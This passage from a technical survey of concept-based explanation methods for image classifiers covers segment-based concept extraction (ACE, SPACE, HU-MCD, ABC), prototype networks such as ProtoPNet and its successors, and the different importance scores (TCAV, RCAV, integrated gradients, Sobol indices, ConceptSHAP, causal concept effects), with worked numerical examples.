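Other researchers kept ACE's idea of cutting up images but changed how the pieces are made. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) deals with factory inspection, where a small hole may be normal and a larger one a defect. ACE's resizing erases that difference. Ghorbani and colleagues had presented ignoring size as a strength, because ACE recognised two car windows as the same concept even though one was twice as big.

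Posada-Moreno and colleagues also point out a mismatch in how ACE uses TCAV. The concept images are resized segments with grey filling, while the comparison images are whole photographs, so the CAV may partly reflect the resizing and filling instead of the concept.

SPACE divides each image into equal squares and keeps the 10 per cent that are most important according to Grad-CAM. It repeats each square until it fills the input, so the square doesn't have to be resized. It then groups the tiled images with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It also tiles random squares to make the comparison images for TCAV.

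The researchers tested both methods on a network that detected cracks in concrete with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Cracks were the only feature that distinguished the two classes. In two example runs, SPACE returned one concept each time, which showed cracks and scored 1. In three runs of ACE, 80 per cent of the concepts showed plain concrete. No concept scored above 0.61, and most of the concepts that showed cracks scored close to 0. Those low scores are almost certainly wrong, given how well the network detected cracks.

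SPACE can't find a concept in a region that Grad-CAM rates as unimportant, and tiling a patch creates seams between the copies. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that seams rarely resemble factory defects. This argument is weaker for ordinary photographs, where a repeated patch could look like a texture.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, which combines MCD with better segmentation. MCD's heatmaps follow the coarse activation grid, so they look blocky and often don't match the outlines of objects. HU-MCD cuts out pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines drawn by people. It then passes a mask through the classifier along with the image and discards values that depend only on the hidden area, instead of filling the surroundings with grey.

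In one study, 41 participants matched a highlighted region to the correct concept 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, compared with 43 per cent for ACE and 31 per cent for MCD. Many of MCD's concepts were recognisable but hard to tell apart. HU-MCD also did better than both when the researchers deleted its top concepts from images. But HU-MCD's concepts are clear partly because the segmentation model divides images the way people do, whether or not the classifier does. Vielhaben and colleagues had warned that pushing explanations towards familiar concepts can make a network look more interpretable than it is.

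ABC instead uses the classifier's activations to decide where to cut. Each number in a layer's stack forms a map over the grid. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (2026), Bianchi, Campi and colleagues group similar maps and average each group, which gives three to eight average maps per image. They segment each average map with SLIC, choose the segment that best captures the most active area, and crop the matching rectangle from the photograph. Their version of the network accepts inputs of any size, so the crops don't need to be filled or resized. NMF then extracts the concepts, and ABC discards incoherent ones and merges those with similar CAVs.

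In a matching game with 216 people and three options per question, participants scored 95 per cent with ABC's concepts and 69 per cent with CRAFT's. The merging may explain some of that gap, since it makes the wrong options look less like the right one. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that overlapping concepts hurt CRAFT's result. The study doesn't show how much the new cropping method helped by itself.

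### What the user still chooses

None of these methods is fully automatic, because the user has to choose a layer, the source images and the number of concepts (or a rule for setting it). The table lists the choices made in the main experiments.

| Method | Layer | Number of concepts | Source images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | "mixed_8" | 25 clusters before filtering | 50 images of the class |
| ICE | Last convolutional layer | 5 to 50, and 10 in the study with people | Images of the class |
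| CRAFT | A late layer, then earlier ones if needed | 25 | Images that the network assigns to the class |
| SPACE | Last layer before the output | Set by the clustering algorithm | Images of the class |
| MCD | Last hidden layer | Enough for a completeness score of 0.5 | Any set the user chooses |
| HU-MCD | Last hidden layer | Average number of segments per image | 400 images of the class |
| ABC | Last convolutional layer | Best of 7 to 20, then filtered | 500 images of the class |

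Researchers disagree about which layer is best. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because the concepts' weights are exact there, while Fel and colleagues warn that late layers blend concepts that earlier layers keep separate.

A rule that sets the number of concepts still depends on settings that someone has to choose. MCD needs a target for completeness, and SPACE needs a size for its squares. Bianchi and colleagues set ABC's thresholds for discarding and merging concepts by looking at the results.

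The source images limit which concepts a method can find. Fel and colleagues select images by the network's prediction instead of the correct label, to include its mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues assume that a concept too rare to show up in 500 images is unlikely to matter much. ACE's filter relies on a similar assumption, which is risky when the aim is to find hidden faults. If a text tag appeared on only a few X-rays, ACE could delete the tag's cluster before TCAV scored it.

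## How do prototype networks score image parts while classifying?

TCAV and ACE score concepts in a network that has already been trained. ProtoPNet instead classifies each image using only scores for how closely parts of the image match its stored prototypes. Chen and colleagues trained it on bird images labelled with the species but not with parts such as heads or wings, so training did not require a prototype to be a part that people could name.

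### From image to logit

ProtoPNet uses the convolutional layers of a standard network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet. Two small extra layers then produce the 7 by 7 grid of activations. The list of numbers at each of the 49 positions represents an image patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels, although pixels outside the patch also influence it.

Next comes the prototype layer, which holds ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species. A prototype is a list of the same length as a patch's list, so the layer can compute the distance $d$ between the two. It converts each distance into a similarity and keeps the best match in the image:

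$$\text{score} = \max_{\text{patches}} \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21. The score falls towards zero as the distance grows.

For each class, the final linear layer multiplies all 2,000 scores by weights and adds the results to get the logit. During the first part of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

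Suppose the best match for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head has a squared distance of 0.02, and the best match for a Brewer's sparrow's head has a squared distance of 0.3. The scores are log(1.02/0.0201), about 3.93, and log(1.3/0.3001), about 1.47. Together they add 3.93 − 0.73, or about 3.2, to the logit for "clay-coloured sparrow" and 1.47 − 1.96, or about −0.5, to the logit for "Brewer's sparrow".

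These numbers are close to a real example from Chen and colleagues, in which a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for the head of its own species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. With the same $\epsilon$, the squared distances would be about 0.019 and 0.31, so the logarithm turns a sixteenfold difference in squared distance into a less than threefold difference in score.

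Unlike a TCAV score, a ProtoPNet score contributes an exact amount to the logit, equal to the score times its weight. But the score reflects only the best match in the grid, so a wing prototype gets the same score wherever the wing appears, and a second, equally good match adds nothing.

### Training in three stages

The first stage uses gradient descent to adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the final weights stay fixed. It minimises the usual penalty for wrong predictions (cross-entropy) plus two further costs:

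$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its class, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that class. The cluster cost (Clst) is low when each image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost (Sep) is low when each image's patches are all far from the prototypes of other classes.

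For example, if an image is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the closest prototype of its own class and 0.6 from the closest prototype of any other class, it contributes 0.1 to the average for the cluster cost and −0.6 to the average for the separation cost. In *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024) use the original weights of 0.8 for the cluster cost and 0.08 for the separation cost. With these weights, the image adds 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.032 to the total.

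Neither cost compares the prototypes of one class with each other, and one close prototype is enough to keep the cluster cost low. Several of the ten prototypes can therefore match the same part of the bird.

The second stage is projection. It replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images of its class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z-p_j\rVert,$$

where $Z_j$ contains all the patches from those images.

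The third stage adjusts only the final weights. It again minimises cross-entropy, but adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights between prototypes and other classes, which pushes them from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues wanted fewer arguments of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B". In the sparrow example, a weight of 0 would raise the contribution from 3.2 to 3.9. The penalty doesn't always succeed. *ProtoMask* (2025) reports that negative weights persisted in its experiments with ProtoPNet. Training can repeat the three stages.

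### What projection guarantees

Projection makes every prototype identical to the activation of a real training patch, so the patch can be shown as a picture. Without projection, a prototype could be a list of numbers that no image produces. To show the patch, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the source photograph and draw a rectangle around the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest similarity. Li and colleagues warn that any smooth shading in such a map probably comes from the enlargement, since the grid has only 49 values.

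Projection moves the prototypes, so it can also change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage for images that the network classified correctly beforehand. If each class has $m'$ prototypes, and projection moves them only slightly compared with their distances from the image's patches, then the correct logit can fall by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

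and every other logit can rise by at most the same amount. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the theorem allows. The prediction can't change if the correct class leads by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$.

This guarantee is weak in practice. With ten prototypes per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ is always more than 10 log 2, or 6.9, so the correct logit must lead by about 14. The proof also assumes that each prototype's best-matching patch stays the same and that prototypes have a weight of exactly 0 for other classes. Actual changes may be much smaller than the limit, but one has to measure accuracy after projection to find out. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) note in *This Looks Better than That* that projection can reduce accuracy early in training, though the effect settles later.

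The theorem concerns only the network's output. It doesn't guarantee that people will see in the patch what the network responds to, and projection is limited to patches in the training images.

### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs. They cropped the photographs using bounding boxes supplied with the dataset, which removed much of the background, so the network did not have to locate the bird. The table compares ProtoPNet with ordinary networks trained on the same crops.

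| Base network | ProtoPNet accuracy (%) | Ordinary network accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network for both versions of VGG, but less accurate for the other four base networks, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect.

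The versions based on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 scored 72.7, 74.4 and 75.7 per cent on full photographs, 4 to 6 points lower than on crops. In a comparison by Willard and colleagues, also on full photographs, ProtoPNet ranged from 4.6 points below the ordinary network to 2.4 points above it.

On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy came within 3 percentage points of the ordinary networks'. Three combined ProtoPNets reached 91.4 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent for the best specialised network that Chen and colleagues cite. Scoring parts before classifying therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on these tasks, in which all the classes share the same few parts and differ in detail.

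### Other ways to measure similarity

ProtoPNet's distance depends on both the size of the numbers in a patch and their proportions. For a prototype (0.6, 0.8) and a patch (0.3, 0.4), whose numbers are half as large, the squared distance is 0.25, so the score is only 1.61 out of a possible 9.21. Many later designs use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths. It gives this pair a score of 1, the highest possible.

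TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet both made this change. TesNet also pushes the prototypes of a class to point in different directions, and Deformable ProtoPNet also builds each prototype from several small pieces that can shift relative to one another. Both were more accurate than ProtoPNet, but it was unclear which change made them more accurate.

Willard and colleagues gave each variant the same amount of computation to search for good training settings. On uncropped bird images, ProtoPNet with cosine similarity and the first settings they tried beat the best-tuned version with ordinary distance for all six base networks. Their best cosine version reached 86.4 per cent accuracy, using a base network pretrained on a large collection of nature photographs. Letting the pieces of a prototype shift made little difference. Much of the progress reported for later designs may therefore come from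 the similarity measure and careful tuning.

Li and colleagues also found that cosine similarity worked better than ordinary distance. With DenseNet-121 as the base network, accuracy on birds was 69 per cent with cosine similarity and 34 per cent with ordinary distance. A gap that large is hard to believe, because Chen and colleagues had reached 74 per cent with ordinary distance and the same base network, even on full photographs.

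Some designs, such as MGProto, represent each prototype as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which has a spread as well as a position. When the spread is wide, a patch's score drops less with distance from the prototype, which allows for parts whose appearance varies a lot between photographs.

### Changing how the scores combine

ProtoPool keeps the ordinary distance but scores a prototype by its maximum similarity over the grid minus its average similarity. A prototype with a similarity of 4 at one position and 0 at the other 48 scores 3.92, while one with a similarity of 4 everywhere, as a prototype of plain sky might have, scores 0. ProtoPool also lets several classes share a prototype. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, in which the similarity to a prototype determines which branch to take.

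In PIP-Net, published in 2023, each number in a patch's list stands for one prototype, as *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) explains. A softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1 at every position, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype can't strongly match another. PIP-Net then takes each prototype's highest score across positions, as ProtoPNet does, and combines the results using weights that can't be negative and are mostly zero.

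These weights affect how much of the decision a short explanation can cover. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the highest-scoring prototypes must be listed before their scores guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other scores are. For birds, ProtoPNet needed an average of 314 prototypes and PIP-Net needed 18. An explanation that shows ProtoPNet's top ten therefore usually leaves out evidence that could, in principle, change the result. PIP-Net's advantage was smaller on flowers, and on pets it needed more prototypes than ProtoPNet (131 against 99). A second counting method, which uses PIP-Net's zero weights, reduced its figure for pets to 30.

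*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) addresses the same problem by classifying each image with a single activated prototype. It also drops projection, because projection changes the prototypes suddenly, which can hurt accuracy.

### Keeping prototypes apart

Duplicate prototypes remain a common complaint. *Diverse by Design* (2026) shows a ProtoPNet class with five prototypes on the background and others on nearly identical patches of wing. Chen and colleagues had also noticed background prototypes and removed many by checking whether a prototype's closest training patches came from a mixture of classes. That check doesn't remove duplicates of a real object part.

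Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that training itself causes the duplication. Cross-entropy rewards a network for making images of the same class look alike internally, and the prototypes then crowd around whatever remains. Their method, AMP, forces the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular vectors of length 1, so no two can coincide. The logit for class $c$ is

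$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_{k} \sigma_{c,k} \max_{z \in \text{patches}} (u_{c,k}\cdot z)^2,$$

where $u_{c,k}$ is a prototype and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is a learned weight that can't be negative. Training can set a weight to zero and so remove a prototype that isn't needed. Most bird images ended up with three active prototypes out of an initial ten.

On cropped bird images with ResNet-50, AMP reached 88.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.0 for ProtoPNet and 85.1 for the ordinary network. Accuracy fell to 85.2 without the perpendicularity rule, so the rule seems to help. But perpendicular vectors don't have to represent different body parts, and AMP needs two extra loss terms to make each prototype respond to a small, separate region. Because of the square in the formula, a patch whose vector points directly away from a prototype scores as high as one whose vector points towards it.

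*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training. Each class is assigned a few output channels, and the convolutional layers must learn to activate them. Like PIP-Net, OPAL applies a softmax across the channels at every position and keeps each channel's maximum. It scales the resulting vector to length 1 and compares it with an ideal vector for each class, in which that class's channels are equally active and the rest are zero. The logit is minus the distance to this ideal vector, so an image scores highest for a class when all of that class's prototypes are present. OPAL needs no projection or extra loss terms, and Carretero and colleagues report higher accuracy than ordinary networks with the same base. However, its explanations only point to regions of the new image and provide no stored training patch for comparison.

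### Prototypes on top of frozen networks

Recent designs often leave a large pretrained network unchanged and learn only the prototypes and final weights. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) first groups the network's patches around a fixed number of prototypes, without using class labels. It then computes each patch's cosine similarity to every prototype and applies a sharp softmax, which gives nearly all of the score to the closest one. With ResNet-50, it classified birds with 82.5 per cent accuracy, two points below the ordinary network. Each prototype is closer to the average of a group of patches than to a copy of a real patch, although the paper describes the prototypes as grounded in the training data. *DisParQ* (2026) also learns a shared set of concepts without class labels, and assigns each patch to exactly one.

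Many of these frozen networks are vision transformers, in which all positions exchange information, so the list of numbers at a bird's head may also describe its wings or the branch it sits on. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) cites designs that restrict each prototype to a small neighbourhood of positions. This makes the highlighted region compact, but information from the rest of the image can still reach those positions through the earlier layers and affect the score.

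## What do the different importance scores measure?

Researchers use the word "importance" for ProtoPNet's contributions to the logit, for TCAV's share of images and for several other quantities, which can rank the same concepts differently. Most of these quantities bear on one of three questions:

- Would the class's score rise if the image had more of the concept?
- How much did the concept contribute to the score of this image?
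- Does the prediction need the concept?

A concept's importance can depend on the score used, even for a single photograph. Suppose a police van has blue lights on its roof and "POLICE" written on its side. The lights may have contributed a lot to the logit, yet making them brighter might not increase it, and the network might still recognise the van by its lettering with the lights edited out.

### The size of the sensitivity

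TCAV keeps only the sign of each concept sensitivity, which is the slope of the logit along the CAV. The obvious alternative is to average the sensitivities over the $N_k$ images of the class:

$$\bar{S}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x} S_{C,k,l}(x).$$

The two scores can disagree completely, as in this example with four images:

| Concept | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
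| A | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, −0.1 | 0.75 | 3.725 |

TCAV ranks A higher, but B is more than 370 times as important by the average. The average is the better score here for finding what affects the logit, since A barely changes the logit.

When sensitivities are averaged across images, 5 and −5 cancel out, so a concept with strong but opposite effects on different images looks irrelevant. The size of a sensitivity also depends on how a layer scales its numbers. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) describe a small network whose output is 0.1 times one concept plus 1 times another, so the second concept matters ten times as much. If a hidden layer stores the first concept at a hundredth of its size, the sensitivities at that layer are 10 and 1, which reverses the ranking. They found that such extreme scaling rarely matters in trained networks.

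### Taking a larger step

The sensitivity is the slope of the logit along the CAV, so it describes only the effect of a very small step. For example, if a step of length $t$ changes the logit by $t - 0.2t^2$, the sensitivity is 1, but a step of length 10 lowers the logit by 10.

RCAV, the method that Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, takes the larger step and measures the result:

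$$R_{C,k,l}(x) = p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\alpha v_C^l\big) - p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step length, set to 10, and $p_{l,k}$ is the second half of the network followed by the softmax. RCAV therefore measures a change in probability, not in the logit. A large step may produce an activation unlike any from a real image.

To test RCAV's scores on single images, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on tissue slides in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and recorded how much the prediction moved. RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast in 92 per cent of cases, while TCAV's sensitivities did so in 45 per cent, no better than guessing. The gap was smaller for textures on clothing, at 64 against 53 per cent. The test is somewhat unfair to TCAV, which was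 designed to describe whole classes, but it shows that a slope can be a poor guide to the effect of even a small real change.

For a whole class, RCAV takes the share of images whose probability doesn't fall and subtracts 0.5. Like TCAV, this counts only signs.

Pfau and colleagues also replaced TCAV's t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the concept images many times, compute a score after each shuffle, and check how often these scores are at least as extreme as the real one. For combinations of concept and class that they considered irrelevant, such as colour for "apron", the t-test always reported a significant effect, while their test never did after correction for multiple testing. However, they chose these combinations by intuition, so some of the effects may have been real.

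### Dividing up the logit

A concept's contribution compares the image's logit with what it would have been without that concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to calculate it for methods such as ICE, which rebuild an activation from concepts. Insertion starts with no concepts and adds one. Occlusion starts with all of them and removes one. Gradient-times-input multiplies each concept's strength by the slope of the logit with respect to that strength.

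All three agree if the logit is a weighted sum of the concept strengths plus a constant, as is usually the case just before the final linear layer. In the earlier ICE example, "eye" contributes 2 and "mouth" contributes 3 under any of the three rules. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that, in this linear setting, several such scores are equally good by three common measures of faithfulness.

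At earlier layers the rules can disagree. Suppose a logit equals the product of two concept strengths, 2 and 3, so that neither concept counts without the other. The logit is 6, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Contribution of each concept | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 6 |

Only integrated gradients, a method first developed for pixels, gives contributions that add up to the logit. It averages the slope for each concept as all the strengths grow together from zero to their actual values, then multiplies that average by the concept's strength. The slope for the first concept grows from 0 to 3, so its average is 1.5. Multiplying this by the concept's strength of 2 gives a contribution of 3.

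Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly, they add up to the logit computed from the rebuilt activation. Kůr and colleagues point out that this logit can differ from the network's own if the concepts rebuild the activation badly.

### Visual-TCAV

De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients to measure the contribution of a concept that a user has chosen. Their method, Visual-TCAV, starts with the contribution of every number $a_i$ in the image's activation $a$:

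$$\text{IG}_i = a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_{l,k}(ta)}{\partial a_i}\,dt.$$

These contributions add up to the difference between the image's logit and the logit for an activation of all zeros. Visual-TCAV discards the negative contributions and rescales the rest so that their sum for each class is proportional to how far that class's logit rose above its all-zero level. The sum is 1 for the class whose logit rose most.

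The next step is to decide how much of this belongs to the concept. Visual-TCAV fits a CAV by subtracting average activations and then averages it over the grid, which gives one weight $w_i$ for each number in the stack. It sets negative weights to zero and scales the largest to 1. It also makes a concept map, whose value $M_p$ says how strongly grid position $p$ matches the concept, from 0 to 1. The score for concept $C$ and class $k$ is

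$$A_{C,k} = \sum_p M_p \sum_i w_i\,\widehat{\text{IG}}_{p,i},$$

where $\widehat{\text{IG}}_{p,i}$ is the rescaled contribution of number $i$ at position $p$.

Suppose only one position matters, and its two numbers contribute 0.75 and 0.25. A concept that fully matches this position and has weights of 1 and 0.2 scores 0.8. Another full match with weights of 0.5 and 1 scores 0.625. The two scores add up to 1.425, more than the total contribution of 1, because both include contributions from the same numbers. De Santis and colleagues therefore warn against adding the scores of different concepts.

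Unlike TCAV, the method can explain a single misclassification. When a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit. Bianchi and colleagues use the same score for the concepts that ABC extracts, so a user can compare those concepts directly with ones chosen by hand.

De Santis and colleagues score a concept's importance for a whole class by averaging its scores over many images. If a concept appears only occasionally, such as pews in photographs of churches, they use only the images that show it. This average measures how much pews contribute when they are present, but not how often the network relies on them. Averages can also hide that the network uses different concepts to make the same prediction. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues grouped images of espresso by their most important concepts, they found separate strategies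 based on foam, latte art and the cup's handle.

Contribution scores can miss a network's reliance on the absence of a feature. In the experiment with letters in coloured squares, the network trained only on marked images classified any image with neither a "C" nor a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it contained a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" a score near zero, but it could not score the absence of the other two letters, because something absent from an image has no activation to which a method could assign a contribution.

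### Share of the output's variance

CRAFT scores its concepts by how much the output varies when their strengths vary. Fel and colleagues chose this approach because gradients in neural networks are noisy, especially at layers far from the output. They multiply each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation, and run it through the rest of the network. After many repetitions, they calculate the total Sobol index of each concept $i$:

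$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\text{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the output, $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the set of random numbers for all the other concepts. The numerator is the variance from changing concept $i$ alone, averaged over many settings of the others.

If "eye" contributes 2 to the logit and "mouth" contributes 3, the output is $2M_1 + 3M_2$ plus a constant. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 4 to 9, so the indices are 0.31 and 0.69, although the contributions are 40 and 60 per cent of the total. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 3 gets the same index as one that raises it by 3.

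A concept's total index includes its interactions with other concepts. If the logit is the product of two concepts' strengths, each concept has an index of 0.57, and the indices add up to more than 1 because both include the joint effect. An index near zero is good evidence that the concept makes little difference at that layer, whatever the strengths of the others. A high index is weaker evidence that the concept is necessary for a prediction, since the random numbers may have also weakened another concept that could have supported the same prediction.

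### Share of recovered accuracy

In their review, Yeh and colleagues distinguish concepts that are related to a prediction from concepts that are sufficient to explain it, because a user may find ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still miss the one that matters most.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure sufficiency with a completeness score. They reduce each part of an image to a few numbers that say how closely it matches each concept. A small extra network learns to rebuild the activation from those numbers, and the original network's remaining layers classify the result. The completeness of a set of concepts $S$ is

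$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

If accuracy is 10 per cent for guessing, 90 per cent for the network and 70 per cent using the concepts, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. MCD also has a score called completeness, but it depends on the class's weights, not on accuracy.

ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness of all $m$ concepts among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group of players has earned:

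$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

The formula averages the increase in completeness from adding concept $i$ over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.5, B alone has 0.4, and both together have 0.8. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.45. B's score is 0.35, and the two scores add up to 0.8.

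ConceptSHAP can credit concepts that work only in combination. Yeh, Kim and colleagues consider a classifier that checks whether an odd number of concepts is present, when each is present half the time. Knowing all but one of the concepts is no better than guessing, so that set has a completeness of 0. With four concepts, ConceptSHAP gives each a quarter of the credit, whereas a slope-based score may miss them.

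However, a high share doesn't mean that a prediction needs the concept. If two concepts are duplicates and either alone gives a completeness of 0.8, each gets a share of 0.4, even though the classifier would lose nothing without one of them. Completeness also compares predictions with the correct labels and uses a newly trained network to rebuild the activation. So it can show that the concepts carry enough information to get the right answers, but not that the original network uses them in the same way.

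Two measures of importance ranked concepts differently when Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of film reviews. One concept consisted of blunt criticism, another of milder complaints. Adding a few phrases of blunt criticism to every review lowered the average score for "positive" from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding milder complaints lowered it only to 0.36. Yet ConceptSHAP gave the milder concept the larger share, 0.31 against 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the blunt one doesn't cover.

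### Changing the concept in the image

All the scores so far alter or analyse activations inside the network. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, change the image. They define the causal concept effect as

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big],$$

where $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means putting the concept into the image and leaving everything else as it was. This differs from comparing photographs that happen to contain the concept with photographs that don't. Street scenes with cars may often contain bicycles too, so a bicycle classifier will give them higher scores on average, even if editing out the cars would change nothing.

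Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on images of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They made most horizontal bars red and most vertical ones green, and then recoloured each test image to find the true effect of colour. They also computed TCAV scores:

| Red among horizontal bars (%) | Red among vertical bars (%) | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
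| 60 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The first row shows a clear conflict, even though TCAV's neutral value is 0.5 and not 0. In another run, 90 per cent of horizontal bars and 10 per cent of vertical bars were red. Recolouring had no effect, but the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class made the score misleading. The sign count may also have contributed.

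Most concepts are harder to edit cleanly than the colour of a bar. For example, estimating the effect of a person's sex on a classifier for "doctor" would require a second picture, showing a doctor of the other sex in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximate such pairs with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a few settings, one of which is the concept. For the bars, generating both pictures from scratch gave estimates close to the true effect, such as 0.59 when it was 0.58, but altering a given image gave only 0.30. The generator learns from the same skewed data as the classifier, so it may add a bicycle whenever it adds a car.

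The causal effect is the most direct test of whether a prediction needs a concept, but a low value doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept. If either blue lights or lettering is enough for the network to identify a police van, removing only one of them from a van that has both doesn't change the prediction, so each has an effect of zero on such vans.

### When a concept isn't a single direction

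Using a CAV assumes that one direction in the activations points towards the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why this assumption can fail. In a layer with two activations, for example, tigers might lie near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these classes from the rest, so the network can classify them all, but no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the others. Both groups also have the same average, (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction.

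Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one. Their classifier judges an activation by its closeness to the examples with and without the concept, so the "striped" region can consist of several separate clusters. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside this region $H_C$:

$$\text{TCAR}_{C,k} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } f_l(x) \in H_C}{N_k}.$$

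The TCAR score is the fraction of a class's images that fall in a concept's region, so if 45 of 50 zebras fall in the "striped" region, the score is 0.9. The regions separated concepts more accurately than CAVs did, and the scores agreed better with human labels. But the formula doesn't include the class logit. If a layer encoded the grass behind cows but later layers didn't use it, "grass" would still get a high TCAR score for "cow". The score shows that a concept is common in a class and that the layer encodes it, but not that the prediction depends on it.

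Concept gradients keep the link to the logit. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the concept, which gives a function $g$ from the activation to the amount of the concept. At each image, they compare the gradients of $g$ and of the logit:

$$\text{CG}_{C,k}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(a)\cdot\nabla h_{l,k}(a)}{\lVert\nabla g(a)\rVert^2}, \qquad a = f_l(x).$$

The concept gradient estimates how much the logit rises per unit of the concept. Suppose $g = a_1^2 + a_2^2$ and the logit is $3a_1 + a_2$. For an image at (1, 0), the gradient of $g$ is (2, 0), so the concept gradient is 6/4, or 1.5. At (0, 1) it is 2/4, or 0.5. The direction that increases the concept differs between the two images, so a single CAV can't represent it. If $g$ is linear, the direction is the same everywhere, and the concept gradient has the same sign as the ordinary sensitivity.

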